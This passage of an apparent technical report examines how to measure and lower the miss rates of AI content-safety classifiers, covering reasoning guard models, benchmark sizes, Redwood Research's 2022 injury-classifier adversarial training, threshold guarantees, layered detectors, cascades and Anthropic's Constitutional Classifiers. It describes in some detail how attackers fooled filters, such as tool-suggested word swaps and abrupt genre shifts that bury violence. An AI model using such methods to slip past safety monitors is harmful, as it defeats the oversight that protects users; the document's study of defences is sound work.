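Accuracy, by contrast, was higher with reasoning (80.6%) than without it (76.9%). The version with reasoning reached 76.9% recall at its default threshold only by flagging 15.3% of harmless texts. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model without this training, also did worse with reasoning at the 1% limit, catching 8.1% of harmful texts when it reasoned and 31.7% when it didn't.

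To find out why, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. For one harmless message, the estimated probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average score across all false alarms rose in the same way, which helps explain why most of the scores described earlier were near 0 or 1.

The average may exaggerate how much reasoning lowers recall at a 1% limit on false alarms, because some of the test sets are small. HarmBench's response set has 329 harmless texts, so the limit allows three false alarms. Four harmless texts with scores near 1 are enough to push the threshold above almost every harmful text, and those four could be mislabeled. With reasoning, recall on this set fell from 89.0% at the default threshold to zero at the 1% limit. But the effect is real, since it also appears on ToxicChat, which has about 2,500 harmless messages and allows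 24 false alarms. Recall there was 27.3% with reasoning and 63.0% without.

Chegini and colleagues tried two remedies on untrained models. When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, telling it to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1%, though it still did better without reasoning. Averaging the scores from the two modes worked better overall. For Qwen2.5-14B, it gave 33.9% recall at the 1% limit, slightly more than either mode alone, and 81.8% accuracy, about the same as with reasoning.

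### Fixing the miss rate instead

An operator who needs very few misses has to reverse this test by fixing the miss rate and measuring the resulting false alarm rate. The threshold then depends on the lowest-scoring harmful texts instead of the highest-scoring harmless ones.

ToxicChat has 362 harmful messages, so a classifier can miss at most three of them if its miss rate is to stay at or below 1%. The threshold is therefore the fourth-lowest score among the harmful messages, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that score at least that high. For a target miss rate of one in 100,000, the classifier cannot miss any harmful messages, so the result depends only on the one with the lowest score. If that message is actually harmless and was mislabelled, the classifier may appear to need to flag nearly everything to meet the target.

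Polarised scores suggest that reasoning would hurt performance at very low miss rates. A harmful text that the classifier mistakes for harmless gets a score near 0, as do most harmless texts, so a threshold low enough to catch it will also flag many harmless texts. Models that don't reason at length can also make confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard ranks texts well overall but makes many errors with more than 90% confidence.

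The trend in the Apple study suggests the opposite. Reasoning's disadvantage shrank as the limit on false alarms rose, and in some tests reasoning became the better mode. With a 15% limit, the untrained Qwen2.5-32B caught 78.1% of harmful texts with or without reasoning. The study's safety results stop at that limit, where the best average miss rate was still about 22%. Reaching a 1% miss rate would mean allowing many more false alarms, and these results don't show which mode would do better there.

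### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful. They need few resources to run, cover many categories of harm, and can reveal gross failures with very small samples. A classifier that misses half of all threats has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catching 30 independent ones in a row. Anyone about to buy LLM Guard would have benefited from knowing its BELLS result. Harsh and colleagues found that average recall across their 14 models was 78% for suicide and self-harm but only 43% for threats. They also found that Qwen3Guard, the overall leader, caught just 54.5% of the 154 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT while the next four models caught all of them, a gap that an overall score would have hidden.

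Benchmarks are also large enough for modest targets, such as a 1% miss rate, which might suffice for one barrier among several. Supporting that rate takes 299 harmful texts, and most of the sets in the first table have more. The best classifiers in the recent comparisons miss at least 4% of harmful texts, so for now bigger test sets would mostly measure the same failures more precisely.

A classifier's rank on benchmarks may not hold in use. Harsh and colleagues found that their leading models kept the same order when they changed the toxicity cut-off, which is some evidence that rankings are stable. But *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* compares recall on 24 public benchmarks with recall on harmful requests that a chatbot had answered. One of its guards caught 33% of the harmful texts in the benchmarks but 3.5% (95% interval 0.6 to 7.2) of the answered requests.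 Another caught 18% of the benchmark texts and 40% (31.6 to 48.5) of the answered requests, so it would have been the better backup filter for that chatbot despite its lower benchmark score.

### What a benchmark for very low miss rates would need

The 300,000 harmful texts would have to be independent and come from the kind of traffic the classifier will screen. They would support only one claim about the miss rate, covering all harms together. Making the same claim separately for each of the 11 categories in BELLS-O would take 3.3 million texts. BELLS-O has 100 prompts per category, so a perfect score on chemical and biological weapons rules out only miss rates above about 3%.

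The harmless texts should come from the same source as the harmful ones, but far fewer are needed. About 10,000 would be enough to measure a false alarm rate of 10% to within 0.6 percentage points. The testers would have to choose the threshold beforehand, using other data, and publish the classifier's scores as well as its verdicts, so that operators with different needs could see the error rates at the thresholds they would use. They would also have to record which texts are variants of the same original.

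Expert reviewers would need to recheck labels blind, as described earlier, and put doubtful texts in a separate group. BELLS-O leaves doubtful texts out, which makes the miss rate easier to interpret but less relevant to real traffic.

The texts would also have to stay secret, since developers could otherwise train on them. For the most serious harms, the stronger reason for secrecy is that the texts themselves are dangerous. Waibl and colleagues restrict access to their 1,000 harmful responses because of what they contain. A collection of 300,000 working answers to questions about weapons would be extremely dangerous, and building one to test a filter would be hard to justify.

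Building a set of 3,000 harmful requests that chatbots failed to refuse is much more realistic. A classifier that caught all of them would show a miss rate below one in 1,000 on the requests where a filter matters most.

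## The injury-classifier experiment of 2022

In 2022 Redwood Research reported a miss rate of about 0.08% for a filter meant to stop a story generator from ever describing an injury. The lowest miss rate in the previous section was 1.63%. Redwood's task was easier than screening a chatbot, and the filter rejected a quarter of all harmless text. The models were also small even for their time, so the result is a poor guide to what a classifier could do today. But Redwood published an unusual amount of detail, including the text of every miss and, later, an account of what had gone wrong.

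### The task and the labels

The generator was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which a classifier then scored for injury. If the score was too high, the generator tried again, up to 100 times. The stories came from a 300-gigabyte archive of fanfiction.net, where fans post stories about existing characters. According to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an account of the project on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the generator had been trained on about 4,300 stories about Alex Rider and often wrote him into unrelated scenes.

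Ziegler and colleagues wanted a task that small models could handle and on which people without special training could recognise a failure. Labellers still needed an eight-page guide, which covered questions such as whether the undead can be injured (vampires can, but skeletons can't). A new sentence counted as describing an injury if, on the most natural reading, a living person or animal was hurt badly enough to have at least a bruise or a cut. It also counted if it revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death were both treated as injuries.

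The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, an existing language model with 304 million parameters, which the team fine-tuned (trained further) on 166,210 labelled texts. About 10% of the texts were injurious, and the team repeated these up to five times to bring the two classes closer to balance. During training, the team treated texts labelled "unsure" as injurious to make the classifier cautious.

### Three rounds of attacks

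A classifier that rarely fails learns little from more random text, because it already gets almost all of that text right. In adversarial training, attackers instead look for texts that the classifier gets wrong, labellers check them, and the developers retrain the classifier with those texts included. Redwood did this three times, with a different kind of attack each time.

| Round | Source of the texts | Texts added to training | Share labelled injurious |
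|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote them by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3, a much larger language model, paraphrased the handwritten ones | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors rewrote texts with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the first and third rounds, contractors could submit a text they considered injurious once its score fell below 5%. Labellers often disagreed that a text was injurious, and those texts stayed in the training data as harmless examples.

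The tool for the third round highlighted the words that most affected the score and offered replacements for any word, sorted by how far each would lower the score. Ziegler and colleagues print a step-by-step record of one attack on the first-round classifier. The attacker started with a sentence about having to search over a hundred bodies in a building, which scored 67%. Suggested replacements in the opening lines, such as "rifle" for "binoculars", helped bring the score to 27% within eight minutes, and a further batch brought it to 6.6%. The attacker then added a clause by hand about finding a survivor, which raised the score to 11%, but more suggested words cut it to 0.59%. After 23 minutes, the attacker submitted a text that scored 0.2%.

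To measure what each round contributed, the team trained four classifiers: a baseline without adversarial texts and one for each round. For every adversarial text they added, they removed an ordinary one, so each training set had 166,210 texts. Adversarial texts made up 11% of the last classifier's training set.

### A threshold set by story quality

The team wanted to set the threshold as low as possible without readers noticing much difference in the stories. Contractors compared pairs of continuations and chose the better one, with a tie counting as half a win for each. If filtering did not harm quality, the filtered generator should win 50% of comparisons with the unfiltered one. The rule was to take the lowest threshold at which the 95% lower confidence bound on this win rate stayed above 48%.

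That rule gave thresholds between 0.17% and 0.21%, and the classifier rejected any continuation that scored above the threshold. It rejected about 30% of random continuations, but 50% to 60% of those the generator proposed in use. The second rate is higher because a prompt that leads into a fight may need dozens of attempts, and each rejected attempt is included in the rate.

On 5,000 fresh prompts, the four filtered generators won between 49.2% and 49.6% of comparisons. These rates are close to 50% partly because the team recorded a tie, without asking anyone to judge, whenever the unfiltered continuation would also have passed the filter. This is legitimate, since either continuation could have been the filtered one, but it applies to about 70% of prompts. An overall win rate of 49.4% therefore corresponds to about 48% in the comparisons that people judged.

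The average also hides what happens in violent scenes, because few random fan-fiction prompts lead to violence. The Astral Codex Ten account describes a scene with a nuclear bomb in which the only continuation to pass was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time. Nothing passed in 100 attempts on 4 of the 5,000 prompts with the baseline classifier and on 13 with the last one. These prompts included one about a man stabbed in a rage, but one of the classifiers also rejected every continuation of an encyclopaedic passage about eye colour.

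### Two misses among 2,447

The main test used 100,033 new continuations, of which labellers marked 2,447 as injurious.

| Classifier | Misses | False alarm rate | Win rate against the unfiltered generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted attacks as well | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

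The last classifier let through 75.5% of the 97,586 harmless texts, or about 73,700. Its two misses can therefore give three rates:

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious texts (the miss rate) | 2 ÷ 2,447 | 0.08%, or one in about 1,200 |
| All texts | 2 ÷ 100,033 | 0.002%, or one in 50,000 |
| Texts let through | 2 ÷ about 73,700 | 0.0027%, or one in about 37,000 |

Ziegler and colleagues cared most about how often a reader of the filtered stories would still come across an injury, and the last row doesn't quite measure that. Suppose the classifier rejects 49 of every 50 continuations of a fight scene. The test set contains one continuation of that scene, which will probably be rejected and so contribute nothing to the last row. In use, the generator produces continuations until one passes, and the reader sees that one. The researchers corrected for this by weighting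 each prompt by one divided by the share of its continuations that pass, up to a maximum weight of 100.

With these weights, the estimate is 0.0022% for the last classifier and 0.0030% for the baseline. Early versions of the paper gave the baseline figure in the abstract as 0.003%, but the final abstract omits it. The weights of all the passed texts add up to roughly the number of prompts, 100,000, so one more miss on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 0.1%. The researchers give a 95% interval of zero to 0.007% for the baseline, but warn that it is probably too narrow because one such miss could change the estimate so much.

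The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 texts, which gives an exact two-sided 95% interval for the miss rate of about 0.01% to 0.3%, or one in 10,000 to one in 340. Taken at face value, the test rules out a miss rate worse than one in 340 and also one as low as one in 100,000, since a classifier that good would have only a 0.03% chance of missing two or more of these texts.

The interval is much too wide to rank the four classifiers. Even if a new classifier had half the baseline's miss rate and made only mistakes that the baseline also made, which is a favourable case, the team would have needed about 20,000 injurious texts for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is eight times as many as they had.

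### What the classifiers missed

These are the four texts that the classifiers missed:

| What the new sentence implies | Missed by | The researchers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone named Alex died forgotten | Baseline, and the classifiers from rounds 1 and 2 | Clearly injurious |
| A person in a "past life" must have died | All four | Technically injurious, but far from a direct description |
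| Logan "didn't look so good" last time | The classifier from round 3 | Probably injurious, but he might have been drunk |
| Someone has to stay for a few nights, so a wound may be worse than it seemed | The classifier from round 1 | Arguable |

Each of these requires the reader to infer an injury from a remark, unlike the fights and explosions one might expect such a filter to miss. The "Alex" text is only three words of dialogue after a sigh.

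Whether the test rules out a miss rate of one in 100,000 also depends on how one reads a few ambiguous sentences. Both of the last classifier's misses are doubtful. If neither counts, the lower end of its interval falls to zero, and the test can't exclude any low rate. Its one-sided upper bound would be about one in 820. The baseline has one clear miss. If only that one counts, the lower end of its interval is one in 97,000, just above the target.

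### What adversarial training changed

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. The team also compared the classifiers at 20 thresholds between 0.01% and 10% and found no meaningful difference, even at the higher thresholds, which produce many more misses. The baseline classifier had already cut injuries from 2.4% of continuations to about 0.003%. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reduction to the strict threshold.

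The effect appeared when people attacked the classifiers. These are the average times contractors took to find one failure, with 95% intervals:

| | Baseline | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

In another comparison using the tool, the team randomly assigned each contractor a classifier each day without saying which. They then ran every classifier on the texts written to fool the others. Later classifiers caught more of the attacks aimed at earlier ones. Attacks on the last classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had removed some old weaknesses without creating many new ones.

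The doubling was clear progress, but from a low base. One early reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough to make failures impossible for an unaided person to find, and thought the first doubling was probably the easiest. Redwood's researchers agreed that they had a long way to go, and suggested that they had made more progress on attacking the classifier than on defending it.

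The tool's measured benefit also shrank as the evidence improved. An early version of the paper describes a single contractor who found a failure every 20 minutes with the tool and only one in 3.5 hours without it, a tenfold difference. In the later experiment, which used more contractors, the tool helped them find failures 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

### The correction

In September 2022, Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, wrote that the team had fallen well short of its aim. He said the first announcement had been too positive and that the team regretted "giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished". Ziegler and colleagues published the paper that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

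One reason for the correction was a new failure that the paper's co-author Nate Thomas produced in about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool. In the continuation, a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and then the sentence turns into a list of patrol vehicles and watercraft. The text was unambiguous, unlike most of what the contractors had found, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, well below the threshold.

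*Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* prints several more examples like this one, including one in which a man sits in his fireplace and lets the flames lap at his flesh. Several begin with a tender scene, mention the violence briefly and then switch to something like advertising copy. The blog suggests that the other genres make the classifier score the text as less violent, which is plausible, though nobody tested it.

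The team also found that the classifier had never properly learned its adversarial examples. At a threshold of 50%, it let through more than 99% of the tool-assisted texts held back from training, although labellers had marked 79% of the tool-assisted training texts as positive (a share that probably includes the "unsure" answers). Training could still make the classifier harder to attack because, at a threshold near 0.2%, it only had to raise a text's score from, say, 0.1% to 0.3% for the classifier to catch it, even if the classifier still rated the text as almost certainly harmless.

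dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from an even narrower kind of learning. Text written with the tool tends to have odd word choices, and the classifier may have learned to be wary of those without getting better at recognising injuries. If so, the doubled attack times would overstate its robustness to attackers who write differently.

### Why it fell short

The team blamed part of the failure on the instructions to contractors. These asked for injurious texts that the classifier scored as low as possible, so the contractors tended towards borderline cases. In one, a character says a friend made "it" look easy the day before, where "it" means slitting a throat. Training on such indirect examples did little to prevent failures like the exploding eyes. dmz proposed rewarding contractors for blatant injuries instead.

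The team also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool. Many contractors found a trick that worked and repeated it. Collecting the data in many small batches and retraining after each would have stopped the old tricks from working and forced contractors to find new ones. Contractors attacked a threshold of 5%, while the finished filter used one near 0.2%. The easier target produced more data, but Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that the data may have represented the filter's real failures less well.

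The last explanation is that the model was too small. The Astral Codex Ten account gives a prompt in which a character must press a button before a timer runs out, or a crate will crush her legs. The continuation is "Unfortunately, the timer ran out." A small model that can't connect this to the prompt will classify it as safe, however well its developers train it to avoid injuries. dmz therefore wanted future tasks in which only a capable system could cause a catastrophe, such as an AI hacking its own data centre. For injuries, that would mean counting only vivid descriptions and training the generator itself to avoid them.

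This makes sense for research on AI systems with bad intentions, but it doesn't help the operator of a content filter. A threat does the same harm whether the filter misses it because of unfamiliar slang or for any other reason.

### Objections from readers

Some readers of the correction thought Redwood was giving up too easily. Nathan Helm-Burger wrote that the correction might be unfair to what the team had accomplished, since an unfinished task isn't necessarily a failed one. Rubi Hudson asked why Redwood was stopping when it had a list of likely fixes. dmz replied that the fixes would mean starting almost from scratch, and that the team could learn faster from simpler tasks that a computer can check, such as deciding whether a string of brackets is balanced.

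Quintin Pope questioned whether the failures would occur with a different method. When he asked GPT-3 directly about the exploding-eyes text, it wrongly found no injury, but it identified the violence when he had it work through the text one piece at a time. Thomas answered that this was unsurprising, because he had built the text to fool one particular classifier. He thought what mattered was how easily someone could use the same tools to find a failure in GPT-3. Pope pointed out that, without the reasoning step, the text had also fooled GPT-3, a model it wasn't built for.

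Thomas is right that one repaired example proves very little. Pope's method would also make it harder to set a cautious threshold, because a model that reasons first gives a yes or no instead of a graded score. He suggested asking it many times and flagging the text if enough of the answers were yes. But to match Redwood's threshold of about 0.18%, an operator would have to ask more than 500 times per text and reject the text if even one answer was yes.

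### Would a current model do better?

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current model. A reader asked under the correction whether Redwood planned to repeat it with larger models, but nobody replied.

Repeating the experiment on the original test set could not show a miss rate of one in 100,000, because the set has too few injurious texts. The false alarm rate would be more informative, since the set's 97,586 harmless texts are enough to measure it to within about 0.3 percentage points. If a current model caught as many injuries while rejecting 2% of harmless text instead of 25%, the improvement would be clear, and it would matter to operators who can't generate another sentence to replace a rejected one.

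Repeating the attacks could help distinguish between the explanations for the original failure. Testers would need two versions of a current model, one trained only on ordinary labelled text and one that also went through adversarial training. If both resisted attack for many hours, the 2022 classifier probably failed mostly because it understood text poorly. If only the second did, adversarial training is more effective than the first attempt suggested. If both failed within half an hour, neither a larger model nor this kind of training would have solved the problem.

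Attack times from 2022 would not be a fair baseline, because attackers can now ask a language model to write candidate texts. But the testers could also give the same attackers the old classifier, Redwood Research's *injuriousness-classifier-29apr-tool-assisted*, which is still available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

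## Design choices that lower the miss rate, and what they cost

Much of the injury classifier's low miss rate came from a very low threshold. Lowering the threshold is the easiest change an operator can make because it requires no new model or retraining, but the operator has to know how low to set it.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

An operator who wants a miss rate of at most 1% might score a sample of harmful texts and pick the highest threshold at which the classifier misses no more than 1% of them. The true miss rate is then about as likely to be above 1% as below it, because the miss rate on the sample is right at the limit. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) tested this method in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, using 1,000 simulated datasets and a limit of 5% on the more serious error. About half of the resulting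 thresholds had a true error rate above the limit.

Their remedy leaves a safety margin. The operator holds back n harmful texts that the classifier did not train on and sorts them by score. Let α be the target miss rate and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it, say 5%. The operator finds the largest k for which

Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to k,

and sets the threshold at the score ranked k + 1 from the bottom, so that the classifier misses k of the held-back texts.

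This sum also gives the exact upper bound on the miss rate after a test with k misses, so the guarantee requires as many harmful texts as the proof. Both require at least 299 for a target of 1% and about 300,000 for a target of one in 100,000.

A larger sample allows a smaller margin, which saves false alarms. If the operator of the bell-curve classifier knew the score distributions exactly, a 1% miss rate would cost a 1% false alarm rate. An operator who has only a sample pays more:

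| Harmful texts held back | Misses allowed | Typical false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.0% |
| 30,000 | 271 | 1.1% |

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer texts. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) gives its rule for setting a threshold, which for a filter that either catches or misses each text reduces to

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

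With no misses in the sample, a target of one in 100,000 requires 99,999 harmful texts, a third as many as before. But the rule only keeps the miss rate below the target *on average* over the samples the operator might have drawn. An operator who sets the threshold at the lowest of 99,999 scores has a 37% chance of a true miss rate above the target. That may be acceptable to a company that tunes hundreds of spam filters, but it is a poor basis for a single filter against weapons.

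Both guarantees assume that future harmful texts come from the same source as the sample, but attackers have a strong incentive to write texts unlike those in the sample. Label errors can also cause needless false alarms, because a harmless text wrongly marked as harmful tends to have a low score, which pulls the threshold down. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this with a higher threshold that still keeps the true error rate below the limit with high probability. Any such correction depends on what the operator knows about how often labellers err.

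A false alarm rate is much easier to guarantee than a miss rate, because harmless texts are plentiful. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested a 1% false alarm target on language models that screen emails for phishing. Other ways of adjusting the scores were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and by 3 points in the worst case mentioned. The conformal threshold stayed within the target on test emails from the same source.

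### What a false alarm costs

Redwood's story filter could accept more false alarms than a chatbot's filter can, because it could silently replace a wrongly rejected sentence, while a chatbot's user gets a refusal. Accepting more false alarms allows a much lower miss rate. The bell-curve classifier misses one harmful text in 29,000 with a false alarm rate of 25%, compared with one in 17 with a rate of 0.1%.

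Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built filters for requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of error rates. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic gets ten times the weight of the miss rate, because attacks are rare and the researchers want to flag almost no ordinary requests. The false alarm rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks gets less than half the weight of the miss rate. These weights are reasonable for a product with many ordinary users, but they push the threshold away from very low miss rates.

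Silent redrawing has a less obvious drawback, because each new draft gives the filter another chance to miss harmful content. Suppose that 99% of the drafts for some prompt are harmful, and that the filter misses one harmful draft in 1,000 and rejects a quarter of harmless ones. If the generator keeps redrawing until a draft passes, that draft will be harmful 12% of the time. Limiting the generator to five drafts lowers the chance of showing a harmful one to 0.5%, but the user will usually get nothing.

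### Two detectors instead of one

An operator can also add a second detector. Suppose that two detectors each have a 1% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate, and that their errors are independent. The result depends on whether one flag is enough to block a text:

| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1% | 1% |
| Block if either flags the text | 0.01% | 1.99% |
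| Block only if both flag it | 1.99% | 0.01% |

The "either" rule appears to offer a favorable trade-off between misses and false alarms. The operator would have to accept a false alarm rate of 17.5% to get a miss rate of 0.01% from the bell-curve classifier alone.

But the figure of one in 10,000 depends on independence. If the second detector also misses 20% of the texts that the first one misses, the pair misses 0.2%, or one in 500. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for detectors with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

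joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At 1% each, a correlation of just 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate, and one of 0.19 produces the one in 500. The lower the individual miss rates, the more a small correlation matters.

The second detector is still worth having in this example. A single bell-curve classifier with a miss rate of one in 500 would flag 3.8% of harmless texts, while the pair flags at most 2%. However, it would be a mistake to multiply the two detectors' miss rates and report the product as the pair's miss rate.

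Adding a second detector does not reduce the testing needed. To show that it catches at least 999 in 1,000 of the first detector's misses, a tester needs about 3,000 of those misses. If the first detector misses 1% of harmful texts, collecting 3,000 misses takes about 300,000 harmful texts. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about redundant flight software. They found that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at ultra-high reliability.

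### How independent are the errors?

The classic evidence comes from ordinary software. In the experiment with 27 separately written programs mentioned earlier, Knight and Leveson (1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*) rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, with 99% confidence, according to a passage from their conclusion quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*) later noted that the individual programs were extremely reliable and concluded that minor differences in how teams work would do little to prevent shared failures.

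Language models show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models were more likely to agree when wrong, even if different companies had made them. This is only indirect evidence about filters, because there is only one possible wrong answer about a harmful text. But it suggests that buying the best models from two different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors.

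Shared errors also limit the benefit of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of program-writing models in which a vote among five produced less than half the gain expected if their errors were independent. An operator who cares mostly about misses should therefore prefer the "either" rule to a majority vote and accept the extra false alarms.

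Detectors that work in different ways can have misses that are much closer to independent. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on AI agents' actions, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these, and 5.2% got past both, almost five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed text patterns missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of the judges, close to the expected 1.4%. These results probably overstate how well the patterns work, because their developers had tuned or patched them on two of the three sources of test actions. On the third source, the patterns missed more than half.

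Yang also found that a detector's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to another detector. An extra pack of patterns cut the pattern set's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that groups of three judges had missed. A buyer should therefore test a second detector on the first one's misses.

The results are less encouraging when someone is trying to get past the filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards on small open models under attack and found that their failures were not independent. Much of the overlap occurred because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Estimates based on testing each safeguard separately also made the whole stack look better than it was. In one comparison, the estimated refusal rate for harmless prompts was 60%, but the actual rate was 83%.

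A second detector can still be useful, but the operator has to measure the gain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work showing that several versions of a program can improve reliability even when their failures are correlated.

### Cascades and their floor

Running a large classifier on every message is expensive. A cascade saves money by running a cheap classifier on everything and passing only suspicious texts to the large one. A text is blocked only if both stages flag it, so

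overall miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂,

where m₁ is the first stage's miss rate and m₂ is the second stage's miss rate on the harmful texts that reach it. Even a perfect second stage cannot bring the total below m₁. If the first stage misses one harmful text in 200, so does the cascade, at best.

The operator can lower this floor by passing on more traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost as

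total cost = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second. Suppose the first stage adds 0.1% to the chatbot's computing cost and the second would add 25% if it read everything. If the bell-curve classifier is the first stage, the choices are:

| Harmless traffic passed on | Floor on the miss rate | Added computing cost |
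|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.35% |
| 5.5% | 1 in 890 | 1.5% |
| 17.5% | 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% |
| 34.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 8.8% |

Even the last row costs about a third as much as running the large classifier on everything. A false alarm rate of 34.9% would be intolerable if each false alarm caused a refusal, but here each one only sends more text to the large classifier. The cascade therefore gives a chatbot some of the tolerance for false alarms that Redwood's filter had.

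Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that some cascades with a weak first stage did slightly better on a fixed test than their strongest classifier alone. They think the two stages made different errors, so the first removed many of the second's false positives but few of its correct detections. They also warn that if an attacker can fool the weak first stage, the attacker's input never reaches the strong one.

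### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has combined most of these ideas in the filters that guard its Claude chatbots against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It introduced the first version, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of what the filter should allow and block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.

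Language models write the training examples from these rules, and the developers then vary the examples, for instance by translating them. One early training set contained about 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Generated text solves the shortage of harmful examples for training, though not for testing, and the company can produce a new set when its rules change.

The first version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the chatbot's answer. Anthropic says it cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, so about one in twenty attacks that would otherwise have worked still got through. It added 23.7% to computing costs.

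*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. Its first change was to use one classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless on its own but plainly dangerous next to the question. The classifier checks the prompt first, then rechecks the exchange as the chatbot writes. This cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded by more than half, but required 50% more computation than the earlier arrangement.

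The other changes were mostly about getting that cost down:

| System | Exchanges read by the larger classifier | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | All | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | All | 150% |
| Cascade with a smaller language model first | About 10% | 27.8% |
| Cascade with an activation probe first | About 5.5% | 3.5% |

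In the third row, a newer large classifier and a more efficient pipeline account for a threefold saving, and the cascade itself accounts for less than a twofold saving. The smaller model still read everything and made up about 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that cost.

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations the chatbot has already computed. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

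Training a probe to score an answer as it is generated is harder, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, even though it is harmless. The researchers instead give most weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also average the probe's output over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag. Each change helped on its own, and using both worked best.

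The best probe used every layer of the model and had an attack success rate of about 1.4% on a fixed test. The test had about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information out of a chatbot. None of these people's exchanges were used in training. The researchers had set the threshold so that the probe refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Its attack success rate nearly matched that of a much more compute-intensive classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

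An attack success rate of 1.4% is low for a detector that uses so little compute, but it is about 1,400 times the target of one in 100,000. It is also only an approximate miss rate, because language models judged which answers were harmful, and a flag at any point counted as a successful defence even if part of the harmful answer had already appeared. Even if no attacks had succeeded, 7,000 independent harmful exchanges would support an upper bound on the miss rate of only about one in 2,300.

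The probe and the external classifier did better together than either did alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers, which fits Yang's finding about detectors that work differently. The researchers chose each combination's weights on the same data they used to test it, which somewhat inflates the result, although equal weights worked almost as well.

In the final system, the second stage blocks an exchange on a weighted score:

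final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

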